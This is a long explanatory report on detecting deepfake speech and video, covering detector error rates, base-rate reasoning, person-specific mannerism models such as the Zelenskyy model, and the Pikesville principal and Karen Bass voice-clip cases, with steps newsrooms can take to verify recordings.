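Detectors can depend heavily on the traces left by one program. In *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) passed recordings through codecs and similar programs, which rebuilt the speech almost unchanged, then trained a detector to treat the rebuilt versions as fake. When they used the codec Encodec, the EER on fakes made with Encodec fell from 25.4% to 7.2%, but on fakes made with another codec, DAC, it fell only from 43.4% to 38.2%. Training on DAC's output produced the opposite pattern.

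Their best method rebuilt the speech by diffusion and added other changes to the training. It cut the average equal error rate (EER) across five test sets from 15.8% to 8.2%, but the EER on the codec-based fakes was still 20.2%.

Some collections label speech as fake if a neural codec has compressed and rebuilt it, even when nobody has changed a word. A detector trained on such collections might flag a genuine interview if a messaging app had compressed it in a similar way.

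Echo, music and background noise also make detectors less accurate. When Dowerah and colleagues added room echo to test clips, the EER of three leading open detectors rose by about half. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, the retrained detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, 8% less accurate with background noise and 7% less accurate on languages other than English. If the producer of a broadcast interview with background music still has the clean recording, that is therefore the better version to test. The researchers could not identify the cause of many of the detectors' errors by listening.

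Developers disagree about how to alter training clips to improve detectors. *Teffic-Audio* added echo, noise, compression or gaps to about half of its training clips, and credits this with much of its detector's success on difficult recordings. Cui and colleagues found that altering noise, speed and volume during training made their detector worse, even on clean clips. They got better results by disturbing only the high frequencies.

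### Laughter, anger and hesitation

Interviews contain more emotion than most training data. Singh and colleagues say they know of no systematic study of whether detectors work on emotionally expressive fakes. One of their generators, Maya1, can produce laughs, sighs and whispers on request, and two of the three open detectors had EERs of almost 20% or more on it. But the researchers did not compare its emotional clips with neutral ones, so the high error rates could equally be due to the way Maya1 generates sound.

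Detectors can also mistake genuine speech for fake. Developers have trained many of them on scripted studio speech, which, as Chou and colleagues point out, lacks the disfluencies of conversation. Earlier research cited in *Teffic-Audio* found that an unusual speaking style alone can make a detector flag real speech. If Ruth Hallam lost her temper halfway through her interview, her outburst would be among the kinds of speech for which detectors' error rates are least known.

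Some newer systems explain their verdicts. Chou and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general audio model, labelled examples with explanations, then used it on clips unlike their ordinary detector's training data. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, accuracy rose from 50% to 55%. The explanations read well even when wrong. The system rejected one genuine clip because it had no lip smacks or swallows, and accepted one fake because it began with a natural breath, a sound that Gemini 3.8 can produce on request.

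### One false sentence in a long interview

Hallam's interview, with its single inserted sentence, is a hard case for most of these systems because they are designed for short clips that are either all genuine or all fake. Dowerah and colleagues trimmed longer clips because many of the detectors they tested accept only four seconds of audio. A program that did the same to a forty-minute interview would score only the first four seconds.

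The obvious solution is to cut the interview into short windows and score each one. The third-placed team in the AT-ADD challenge did this and took the median, the middle score when all are in order. That is sensible for a clip that is wholly genuine or wholly fake, but a fake sentence that fills two windows out of 600 would barely affect the median. An average would hardly move either. If the genuine windows scored 0.1 and the two fake ones 0.9, the average would be

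(598 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9) / 600 = 0.103

None of these audio studies reports results for a long genuine interview that contains one synthetic sentence. The nearest evidence comes from video. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, detectors were 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and still 17% less accurate after further training.

A checker looking for an insert therefore has to examine the windows one by one, and in a long interview false alarms add up. Thirty minutes is 1,800 seconds, or 600 windows of three seconds each. With a false-positive rate of 1% per window, a completely genuine interview would produce

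600 × 0.01 = 6

false alarms on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting none would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 600 times, or about 0.2%. To keep the chance of any false alarm down to 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine window in 11,700.

In practice, a detector's errors are not independent. A slammed door or a burst of music might set off several false alarms together, and a quiet, clean interview might produce none. Even so, a report that software "found manipulation at six points" in half an hour of speech may describe only normal error.

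The flagged windows can still save time, because a checker can compare six windows, or 18 seconds of audio, with the interviewer's own recording much faster than the full half hour. If the recording does contain a fake insert and the detector catches it, the checker will have about eight windows to compare, two of them fake. The detector may also miss the insert, and a stricter threshold would make that more likely.

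### How many flagged recordings are fake

The value of a flag also depends on how common fakes are among the recordings tested, as it did for human listeners. A hypothetical detector flags 95% of fakes (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of genuine recordings (its specificity). The table shows its results for 10,000 recordings when 1% are fake and when half are.

| | 1% fake | 50% fake |
|---|---|---|
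| Fakes flagged | 95 | 4,750 |
| Genuine recordings flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flagged recordings that are fake | 16% | 95% |
| Fakes passed | 5 | 250 |
| Genuine recordings passed | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Share of passed recordings that are fake | 0.05% | 5% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but five out of six flags in the first column are wrong. A broadcaster that screened its whole archive would get results roughly like those in the first column. A fact-checker who receives only suspicious clips might get results closer to those in the second.

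This detector is 19 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine recording (95% divided by 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, which again gives a 16% chance. The checker has to get the starting odds from other evidence, such as who supplied the recording and whether the interviewer vouches for it. A second detector would multiply the odds by 19 again only if its errors were independent of the first one's, and detectors built on the same pretrained speech model may well make the same mistakes.

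### "No signs found"

A pass changes the odds too, but only if the detector can recognise the kind of fake in question. Suppose the starting odds are even and the detector still passes 95% of genuine recordings, but catches only 73% of fakes, the average for BigVGAN in the AT-ADD challenge. Out of 100 fakes and 100 genuine recordings, it will pass 27 fakes and 95 genuine ones. The chance that a passed recording is fake is then

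27 / (27 + 95) = 22%

With 95% sensitivity it would have been 5%. If the detector does no better than guessing on a generator's output, a pass doesn't change the odds. The checker doesn't know which case applies, because a pass doesn't show which program, if any, made the recording.

A pass is also no evidence against a moved answer or a skilled impression, since neither contains synthetic speech.

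A checker can make a score more useful by testing the detector on undisputed recordings of the same person, preferably from the same room, microphone and programme. If the detector flags those too, a flag on the disputed interview is very little evidence of a fake. If it passes them all, the checker has some reason to think that the voice and the room are not causing false positives, but doesn't know whether the detector can catch a fake. People who quote a detector's percentage in a public dispute seldom report such a comparison, or even say whether the software examined the original file or a compressed copy from social media.

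## Checking a speaker against known mannerisms: the Zelenskyy model

Person-specific detection, unlike general detection, starts with who the speaker is supposed to be. A researcher collects genuine recordings of that person, measures how they habitually move and sound, and checks whether the disputed recording fits the pattern. Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, give the example of Barack Obama, who tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. A deepfake of Obama with a flawless face and voice could still fail the test if the head tilted down during a smile.

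### From a moving face to 190 numbers

The method goes back to Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*. They downloaded speeches, weekly addresses and news interviews by Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. They kept only the segments in which the politician was alone in the picture and talking to a nearly still camera. This left between 2.2 hours (Warren) and 12.5 hours (Obama) of footage per person.

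Free software then took 20 measures of each frame. Sixteen were action units, which are standard codes for facial muscle movements, such as raising the inner eyebrow or pulling up the corners of the lips. The other four were the head's nod and sideways tilt, the mouth's width, and how far the mouth was open. The researchers left out blinking because it did not distinguish people well enough.

Everybody smiles and everybody nods, so the researchers looked at which movements go together. For each pair of measures in a ten-second clip, they calculated the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

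r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the two measures in one frame, x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the clip, and Σ means adding up over all the frames. Suppose a clip had three frames instead of the usual 300, with the head's upward tilt at 1, 2 and 3 and the strength of the smile at 1, 3 and 2. Both average 2, so the top line is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and the bottom line is √(2 × 2) = 2. The correlation is 0.5, meaning that the head tends to rise as the smile strengthens.

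Each of the 20 measures has 19 possible partners, which makes 380 combinations. But that counts "nod with smile" and "smile with nod" separately, so the number of pairs is

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

Each clip therefore becomes a list of 190 numbers. A program called a one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the lists from genuine clips and flags any clip whose list falls outside it. The researchers trained it only on genuine clips of Zelenskyy, though they used some clips of other people to choose its settings. They did not want to depend on examples of fakes because the techniques for making them change too quickly.

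The table gives results from *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* for ten-second clips of Obama. The last column shows how many genuine clips the model accepted when its threshold let through only 1% of the other clips.

| Genuine Obama compared with | AUC | Genuine clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Random people | 0.95 | 62% |
| Comedians impersonating him | 0.94 | 56% |
| Comedians wearing his face (face swap) | 0.95 | 61% |
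| Real footage with a new mouth (lip sync) | 0.83 | 30% |
| His face animated by a performer | 0.97 | 40% |

At that strict setting the model accepted only 30% to 62% of genuine clips. This rose to between 70% and 97% when the researchers took the median score over a longer stretch of video. Lip-sync fakes were the hardest to detect, probably because everything except the mouth really is Obama. A reduced model with only 29 pairs raised the lip-sync AUC to 0.95, but the researchers used some of the fakes to choose those pairs, so the result is weaker evidence that the model would detect new kinds of fakes.

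### Adding hands and voice

In March 2022, a fake video of Volodymyr Zelenskyy announcing Ukraine's surrender spread online and appeared briefly on Ukrainian television. Later that year, *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) presented a model of the president built from 506 minutes of genuine video. The footage covered four settings: public addresses (91 minutes), press briefings (207), a bunker (47) and an armchair (161).

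The Zelenskyy model keeps the 20 facial measures and adds 12 for gesture, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists. Eight more measures describe how the energy of the voice is spread across low and high frequencies. The 40 measures form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. Of these, 284 link two measures of the same kind, and the other 496 link different kinds, such as a nod with a movement of the wrist.

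Some of the most distinctive pairs match habits a viewer could see. Zelenskyy tends to gesture with his left arm and let his right arm hang, so his right elbow and shoulder move together as he sways. When he smiles, the right side of his mouth turns slightly up and the left side slightly down.

Boháček and Farid tested the model on 57 minutes of seven other leaders, including Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin, and 63 minutes of 250 other people. They also tested it on two minutes of lip-sync fakes they had commissioned from a video company and one minute of the fake that had circulated. The table shows how much of this material the model correctly rejected at a threshold that accepted about 99% of genuine clips.

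| Measures used | Other leaders | Commissioned lip-sync fakes | Circulated fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 93.5% | 16.7% | 86.2% |
| Gesture | 61.0% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| Voice | 41.3% | 34.6% | 99.7% |
| Face and gesture | 100% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Gesture and voice | 88.9% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Voice and face | 99.8% | 94.2% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model caught 17% of the commissioned fakes using the face alone, 8% using gesture alone, and 95% using both. This large increase suggests that much of the useful information is in how the face and hands move together.

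The perfect scores in the bottom row are less impressive than they look because the test included only three minutes of actual Zelenskyy fakes. Everyone else in it was a real person standing in for an impostor. The split of the genuine clips also made the test easier. A new ten-second clip began about every sixth of a second, so neighbouring clips shared more than 98% of their footage, and the researchers assigned clips to training and testing at random. Almost every genuine test clip therefore had a near-copy in the training data. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by taking training and test clips from separate stretches of video. On a speech from a later day, the Zelenskyy model might accept far fewer than 99% of genuine clips, and if its users loosened the threshold to compensate, it would catch fewer fakes.

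### A new setting, an ill speaker, an impressionist

The best documented weakness is a change of setting, which matters a great deal for interviews. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* reports that the Obama model, trained on his weekly addresses, still worked on other videos in which he spoke to the camera, with an average AUC of 0.91. But on interviews in which he looked at the interviewer, paused more and tended to look down while thinking, the AUC fell to 0.61, not much better than guessing. Adding interviews to the training data raised it only to 0.82.

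The Zelenskyy model's training data included all four settings, so its results do not show how well it would work in a fifth. Someone checking a disputed interview should therefore compare it with other interviews of the same speaker, preferably with similar seating and a similar camera angle. A hundred hours of podium speeches may be less useful.

Neither team tested a speaker who was tired or ill. The nearest evidence is the slower, thoughtful Obama interviews, which suggest that a tired speaker could easily fail. An injury could be worse, because if Zelenskyy hurt his left arm and began gesturing with the right, a genuine video would lose the model's most distinctive correlation. The classifier measures only how unfamiliar a clip is, so it can reject a genuine one.

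Impressionists were worse at fooling the model than one might expect. The AUC for distinguishing the real politician from comedians was between 0.93 and 1.00 for all five Americans. At the strict threshold, though, the model accepted 97% of genuine clips for Warren but only 22% for Clinton. The comedians were also trying to amuse an audience, so they may have exaggerated. A performer who studied the politician's small habits and practised against similar software might do better.

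### Audio without video

Many disputed recordings are audio only, so 752 of the Zelenskyy model's 780 pairs cannot be used. With the voice measures alone, the model rejected only 41% of the clips of other leaders at the 99% threshold.

Forensic voice examiners have better tools for recognising a speaker, but these can support identifying a good clone as the real person. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, worked with two of the three people who routinely do such comparisons in the Czech Republic. An examiner usually reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the same person speaks in both recordings than if two different people do. One of the examiners analysed 20 Czech recordings this way, knowing that some might be synthetic. The four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four wholly synthetic recordings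 made with ElevenLabs' 2024 service scored 14.9 and 32.7, inside the genuine range, and the examiner did not flag either.

The likelihood ratio correctly reflected that the clones resembled the speaker more than they resembled anyone else, but it compares two human explanations and leaves out the synthetic one. Recordings with a single synthetic sentence were even harder to detect. All four ElevenLabs examples scored between 6.6 and 85.7, and the examiner flagged only one. The ratio would probably give strong support for attributing Ruth Hallam's interview to her, despite its one inserted sentence. The study is small, so it shows that this error happens but not how often.

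A finer test measures how a person pronounces individual sounds. *Profiling the Voice* (2026), from researchers at Wuhan University, divides speech into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, such as "sh" or "ee". For each phoneme, the software builds a statistical model of how the speaker normally says it. It then scores the same phonemes in the disputed recording, giving most weight to the 12 that the speaker pronounces most consistently.

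On Chinese public figures, this profile reduced the equal error rate from 21.1% to 11.4%, and on English-speaking ones from 14.0% to 7.2%. These comparisons use the same speech model with and without the profile, so they are fairer than the paper's comparison with older general detectors, most of which did no better than guessing on these voices. But the speech model was trained on fakes, so the good results do not come from pronunciation habits alone. Even at 11.4%, the software would flag about one genuine recording in nine as fake. It can also show which sounds were suspicious, so an examiner can check them by ear.

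### People with little footage

Boháček and Farid found that they needed at least eight hours of video for each person. A head of state has that much online, but Hallam might have only one forty-minute interview, and if that is the recording in dispute, there is nothing to compare it with. Her family may have videos, but they would show her in settings very different from an interview, such as a birthday party.

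Newer systems need less footage of the speaker because they learn from other people first. *ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) trained a model on 445 hours of video to predict facial expressions from speech, then adjusted a small part of it for each person. *MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on interview footage of thousands of people. This model compares a disputed video with genuine ones of the claimed speaker, without further training.

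Audio checks may need less recorded material. The Wuhan team used 1% of each speaker's genuine recordings, or about four minutes (34 seven-second clips) for the average person in their Chinese collection. *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection* (Salvi, Negroni and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 utterances per speaker, partly so that nearly every phoneme appears often enough. At ten seconds each, that is 17 minutes. A private person's voicemails and recorded meetings might well add up to that, but the recording conditions would vary.

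A checker who has no genuine footage can look for inconsistencies within the video. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) describes software that measures how much a face's apparent identity varies during a video. Too much variation suggests that a program has mapped one face onto another badly, and too little suggests that the program has failed to capture complicated expressions. The software needs no model of Hallam, but it can't show whether the person on screen behaves like her.

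### Generators that learn the same habits

The obvious objection is that a forger can use the same footage. If eight hours of video are enough to train a detector to recognize how Zelenskyy nods, they may also be enough to train a generator to reproduce the nod.

Boháček and Farid argued in 2022 that video generators had no representation of a person's habits and, because they produced only one or a few frames at a time, could not reproduce patterns that take ten seconds to appear. They expected the combination of face and gesture to remain reliable for "at least a few years".

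Those answers no longer hold. *Avatar V* (2026), a report by the video company HeyGen, describes a generator that can make video of any length from a clip of a real person lasting a few seconds to several minutes. Every layer of the network uses the clip as the new footage is generated. The system aims to copy the person's talking rhythm, habitual expressions and gestures as well as their face. A separate part of the model represents motion, and during training HeyGen scored the system on how well it matched the person's movements. The training data linked clips of the same person in different scenes, which should help the model learn habits that persist across settings.

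HeyGen describes its own product's results as "behaviorally recognizable". It reports beating other generators on automatic scores and with human raters, which is much weaker evidence than fooling a detector built for one person. *Talk Like You* (2026), from another research team, reports that current video generators often struggle with fine, person-specific lip movements, and presents a system designed to copy them.

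The best remaining reply is that a forger has to get the links between face, hands and voice right all at once. The jump from 17% and 8% to 95% in the Zelenskyy results supports it, and so does ExposeAnyone, which tests whether a face moves the way this person's face moves when making these sounds. Its score is a ratio:

score = prediction error with the person's settings / prediction error without them

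The score is the error with the speaker's settings divided by the error without them, so a clip doesn't look fake merely because its expressions are hard to predict. If the error is 0.8 with Obama's settings and 1.0 without them, the score is 0.8, and his settings have improved the prediction. If both errors are 1.0, his settings haven't helped, which is a reason to suspect the clip. Shiohara and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.952 on four collections of fakes. Their system also worked on videos from OpenAI's generator Sora 2, on which earlier detectors did poorly.

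But a detector that seems to recognise behaviour may be recognising a face instead. *Unveil the Mask* (2026), which tries to identify the person controlling an avatar, warns that models easily take this shortcut. Similarly, Affatato and colleagues found that the shape of the face alone gave an average AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.906 when they added expression and head movement. Following the measures over time, instead of averaging them, added only about 0.01 to 0.016. They suspect that their shape measurements also pick up some expression, so the comparison may not fully separate the two. The results for their finished system vary a great deal depending on what the forger changed.

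| Collection | Face replaced | Movements taken from someone else | Only the mouth changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 0.908 | Not included | 0.637 |
| DeepSpeak | 0.994 | 0.880 | 0.873 |
| KoDF | 0.969 | 0.897 | 0.972 |

The AUC is highest for replaced faces in two of the three collections. A generator like Avatar V keeps the person's own face and is designed to reproduce their movements too, so the middle and right-hand columns are a better guide to how well such a detector would work against it. Even in those columns, most of the fakes came from programs that weren't designed to copy a person's mannerisms. Neither ExposeAnyone nor MOTIF includes tests on Avatar V.

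A forger could go further and train a generator to match the correlations themselves. Boháček and Farid kept their trained model private to slow this down, but their paper explains how to calculate the 780 pairs, and anyone with the footage could build a similar model. Matching the correlations across face, hands and voice is harder than matching each separately, but there is no strong reason to think forgers will remain unable to do it.

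Person-specific checks withstand compression better than general detectors. Heavy compression reduced MOTIF's average AUC from 0.908 to 0.862, while that of LipForensics, the best general detector in the same comparison, fell from 0.952 to 0.704. For a clip that has passed through several social media platforms, the person-specific check is the better choice if genuine footage of the speaker is available.

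### The late-night hosts

In August 2026, while the American talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel was on his summer break, fake videos on social media showed him joking about the week's news. One of them had more than 230,000 views after three weeks on YouTube. NPR investigated the fakes in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?*, a report published by WNYC.

A fixed setting makes a host easier to imitate. Kimmel stands or sits in one place and talks to the camera, so the software does not have to show him walking, turning round or reacting to another person. Farid, now at Dartmouth College, told NPR that he could often animate a single image of a host with 15 seconds of voice and a script. Viewers also expect to see a host in that setting. Jed Rosenzweig, who edits the news site LateNighter, said that a fake "just has to look like one more Jimmy Kimmel clip" in a feed full of them.

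This kind of forger needs only one image and 15 seconds of sound, so abundant footage matters less to them than to someone trying to copy Kimmel's habits with a system like Avatar V. A detector would also benefit, because it would have years of genuine monologues from one stage and would rarely face an unfamiliar setting. A single still image doesn't show a generator how Kimmel moves his hands, and Rosenzweig noticed odd gestures in the fakes. On this evidence, a person-specific model should catch many of these fakes, though the report describes no such test.

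Most viewers will never run such a check, and cruder fakes than these have spread widely. When ABC suspended Jimmy Kimmel's show in 2025, LateNighter's *AI Clips of Jimmy Kimmel Are Spreading on Social Media* described the fakes in circulation as "technically rudimentary", yet they had hundreds of thousands of views.

The 2026 videos also give a detector very little to analyze. According to Rosenzweig, Kimmel disappears after about ten seconds and the cloned voice continues over news footage. The Zelenskyy method therefore has only one full-length clip of face and hands to check, and the rest of the video provides only the voice.

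## Two disputed recordings: a Maryland school principal and the mayor of Los Angeles

Both recordings are audio clips of less than a minute, so a model of someone's gestures would not have helped in either dispute. In the first, from January 2024, a voice like that of a high school principal near Baltimore insults Black students and Jewish residents. Police eventually traced the clip to a colleague of his. In the second, from December 2026, a voice like that of Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, disparages immigrant workers. Nobody has publicly established whether she spoke the words.

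### How the Pikesville clip spread

The first clip reached three staff at Pikesville High School in an email with the subject line "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording". The recording lasted 42 seconds, according to NCJA, an American criminal justice association. One recipient was Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, the Baltimore Banner reported from the charging documents. A teacher told police she had forwarded the recording to a student "who she knew would rapidly spread the message" and sent it to the media and the civil rights group NAACP.

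An Instagram account about crime in Baltimore posted the clip. One version was heading for two million views within hours, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. The activist DeRay McKesson, who had almost a million followers on X, demanded there that the principal be fired, and admitted months later that the clip had fooled him, as Arab News reported.

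The principal, Eric Eiswert, told detectives on the day the clip began circulating that he had never said these things. He thought somebody had used AI and named Darien as the likely culprit. The school system put him on leave anyway. He received threats, and police guarded his house. Callers overwhelmed the school's front desk. Teachers who believed the recording was genuine worried that somebody had hidden microphones in the building, and one person began taking sensitive phone calls in a parked car.

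Some people who shared the clip had tried to check it first. Alfie Malone, who lives in Baltimore, told the BBC that he had looked up genuine recordings of Eiswert, found that they sounded the same, and shared the clip. That comparison does little to rule out a clone, because a good clone sounds like the real speaker.

The clip also contained school jargon such as "grade-level expectations" and staff names, including Darien's nickname, DJ. Any senior colleague would have known these details as well as Eiswert did.

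### What the experts could establish

Hany Farid examined the clip within days. He told Scientific American that his laboratory's detector had classified it as AI-generated, and that the clip's spectrogram, a plot of its frequencies over time, showed distinct signs of splicing at five points. His verdict was "likely—but not certain".

Other specialists told The Baltimore Banner in March that there was overwhelming evidence that the voice was AI-generated. They pointed to the flat tone, the unusually clean background and the lack of consistent breaths or pauses. Several detection techniques gave the same result, though not with complete certainty.

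The police consulted two experts. Catalin Grigoras of the University of Colorado Denver found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that a person had edited the clip afterwards and added background noise to make it more realistic. In Farid's opinion, somebody had manipulated the clip and spliced several recordings together.

Everyone who analysed the recording thought it was inauthentic, but they described its background differently. One group of experts noticed that it was suspiciously clean, while Grigoras found added noise. Both could be right if the forger laid a little noise over a very clean voice, or the experts may have worked from different copies. Even after the arrest, Farid had not confirmed that the clip was entirely AI-generated and thought there were still questions about how it was made, according to Finley (2024) in *Disgruntled high school athletic director uses AI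 to clone principal's voice*.

### What identified the maker

Nothing in the sound pointed to a particular person, so the police needed evidence from accounts and devices to identify one. Some of that evidence was much stronger than the rest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detector results and traces of AI generation | Software produced at least some of the speech | Who used the software |
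| Splices and added background noise | Somebody edited the clip | Who did, and whether every piece was synthetic |
| Darien's conflict with Eiswert | Darien had a motive | Whether he acted on it |
| Searches for AI tools on the school network | Darien was interested in AI | Whether he cloned a voice |
| Darien's phone number on the sender's email account | Darien circulated the clip | Whether he made it |
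| A paid voice-cloning account to which Darien uploaded Eiswert's voice | Darien made the clip | Whether anyone helped him |

Darien had a motive to fake the recording. Eiswert had started an inquiry into a payment of $1,916 that Darien had authorised to his own roommate, and had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract. But the same grievance could also have given him a reason to pass on a genuine recording.

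The network searches were even weaker evidence. *Athletic director used AI to fake a high school principal's racist tirade* (Finley, 2024) reports that court documents described Darien's use of chatbots that can "tell users what steps to take to create synthetic media", but many people with no interest in cloning anyone used the same chatbots.

The email came from a Gmail account in the name of TJ Foust. According to WMAR's *Disgraced ex Pikesville High athletic director sentenced for using AI*, Darien denied knowing anyone by that name, but the account was linked to his phone number and was first opened at his grandmother's home in Los Angeles. This evidence connected him to the clip's distribution but did not by itself show that he had fabricated it, since an employee who had secretly recorded a real tirade might well use a false name too.

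Detectives had a warrant for Darien's phone but could not get into it for nine months. According to the prosecutor's statement of facts, as reported in *'Life will never be the same'* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), they later found that Darien had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", opened an account on a cloning website, bought a subscription and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. He had also uploaded a file called "Pikesville Principal Being Racist.mp3" to his Gmail account. WMAR adds that he paid through PayPal, that the browsing history led to his home internet address, and that the recordings of the 2023 conversation were on his phone.

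The uploaded conversation is the best piece of evidence, because it was the reference sample for the clone and very few people could have had a recording of a private meeting between the two men.

Much of the trail existed because Darien paid for a commercial service. Farid argued at the time that every cloning company should collect phone numbers and credit card details so that investigators could trace a file to whoever misused the tool. A forger who runs a downloaded model such as VibeVoice at home leaves no such records, although the computer may still hold the reference sample and the drafts.

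### Arrest and plea

Police announced Darien's arrest on 25 April 2024, 99 days after opening the investigation. According to *BCPS athletic director charged after using AI* (2024), the two expert opinions "and further investigation" had given them "conclusive evidence" that the recording was not authentic. The charges were theft, stalking, disrupting school operations and retaliating against a witness.

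A year later Darien entered an Alford plea to a single misdemeanour, disrupting school operations. With such a plea, a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail, out of a possible six, and said it was clear that Eiswert "did not make that recording". Because there was no trial, no defence lawyer cross-examined the audio experts in front of a jury, so the case is a poor guide to how well such analyses would stand up. (The 20-year federal sentence Darien received in November 2026 was for sexually exploiting boys, a separate matter, as WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026) explains.)

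Maryland's legislature considered a bill against using AI to impersonate people in 2025 but did not pass it, according to Newsday. Eiswert, who now runs a middle school, sued Darien and the school system, alleging among other things that the system had refused to correct the record. The Baltimore Banner later reported a settlement on undisclosed terms.

### The Bass clip

On Thursday 3 December 2026, a 23-second audio clip appeared on VeniceIntel, an X account about local crime and fraud in California. The voice says that Los Angeles can stand to lose some gardeners and cooks, because people who cross the border illegally will replace them. John Alle, founder of the Santa Monica Coalition, shared the clip and said that multiple AI sources had verified it, according to *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026).

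Bass responded on Friday in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026): "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated." She called the rhetoric deeply offensive and asked people to check the source of information before sharing it. The statement included no technical evidence. Her team also posted a warning on social media, without identifying the clip or saying where it came from.

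News coverage up to 5 December describes no forensic examination. The public evidence is therefore her denial and Alle's claim, and neither is enough to decide whether the clip is genuine.

Alle's claim is hard to assess because "AI sources" could mean specialised detectors or ordinary chatbots, and the claim as reported includes no names, scores or description of the file. The recording could still be fake even if a good detector classed it as genuine.

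Eiswert's denial was true, but people can also call a genuine recording fake, so Bass's denial is limited evidence. She takes some risk by being so definite, since a full recording could contradict her, but this supports her account only modestly.

*Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* (Seedorff, 2026) reports that Raman's campaign filed ethics complaints in October, during the mayoral race, against a super PAC, a type of political spending group, over an AI-generated voice impersonating her. The incident makes it more plausible that somebody would clone a Los Angeles politician's voice, but it is not evidence about this clip.

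### The steps of an inquiry

Farid told Scientific American that in any investigation he would want several experts to analyse the recording, and investigators to find out who recorded it, where and when, and who leaked it. The Pikesville and Bass cases suggest starting with the file, because all the experts' work depends on it.

1. Obtain the earliest file. This mainly answers the question of integrity. Each upload to a social network can compress the sound again and remove the data that identify the recording device. At Pikesville the earliest known copy came with an email, which also gave police an account to trace. For the Bass clip, a reporter would ask whoever runs VeniceIntel for the file as they received it and the message that came with it.

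2. Find out who recorded it, where and on what device. This answers the question of context, and a recorder who was in the room can also testify to the speaker and the words. A source who is afraid of exposure may still agree to meet a reporter privately and play the original on the device.

3. Seek the full conversation, which helps with words and context. The published transcript of the Bass clip begins in the middle of a thought, with "On UC campuses, but there are always trade-offs". UC is probably the University of California, but the subject of the conversation is missing. In any excerpt, a speaker may be describing somebody else's opinion or answering a question that the listener never hears.

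4. Compare independent analyses. These bear on the speaker, the words and the integrity of the file, but hardly at all on context. Each examiner should receive the same early copy and reach a conclusion before seeing anyone else's. They should also report how their method performs on similar recordings.

5. Check the speaker's whereabouts. This tests the speaker and the context together, using calendars, travel records and witnesses. If Bass was in another city at the supposed time of a meeting, she cannot have spoken in the room. If she was there, that shows only that she could have. The check needs a claimed date and place, and the reports on the Bass clip contain neither.

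A newsroom can attempt all five steps, but it cannot compel an email provider or a payment company to hand over records. At Pikesville, journalists with good experts obtained "overwhelming" evidence in March that the recording was fake, but it took police powers to establish who had made it.

### Why an anonymous clip is harder to check than an interview

In September 2026, the fact-checkers at Lead Stories concluded that a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising Bass and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was genuine (*Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake*, 2026). Six detection tools found that the footage was not AI-generated, which is roughly the kind of support Alle claims for the Bass clip. But Lead Stories also traced the video to Raymond Arroyo's podcast, where it first appeared in the summer of 2025, and other outlets had covered Gibson's remarks.

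The podcast makes one recording easier to check. A checker can ask Arroyo whether he conducted the interview and play the rest of the episode to hear what came before and after the disputed remarks. The producer may also still have the original files. A dishonest interviewer could lie about all this, but would have to do so under their own name, and the guest might present a second recording.

A published interview comes with many claims about its origin, such as a date, a studio and a named host, that a checker can try to disprove. An anonymous clip may come only with the claim that the voice is the mayor's. Because there is less to disprove, a fake clip can go unrefuted for longer.

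The Bass clip is also very short. Its transcript runs to 45 words, too few for most verbal habits to recur.

However, the lack of a history is not evidence of forgery, because a whistleblower who secretly recorded a politician has good reasons to stay hidden and may refuse to answer the same questions a forger would.

### What a newsroom can report meanwhile

Kristen Griffith, an education reporter at The Baltimore Banner, expected the Pikesville story to be simple. Before publishing, she asked Eiswert's union representative for comment, was told the clip was probably AI-generated, and included that in her report. She told the BBC that many readers took it for an excuse and became angrier. She was right to ask for a response, but a denial printed beside a vivid recording does little to counter the recording.

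Farid was annoyed with the outlets that had rushed to publish without vetting the audio. They could not have ignored the story for long, because a principal on leave with police outside his house is news whether or not he spoke the words. But they could have reported those facts without playing the clip or repeating its insults. By the end of January they could also have reported Farid's assessment, including the words "not certain".

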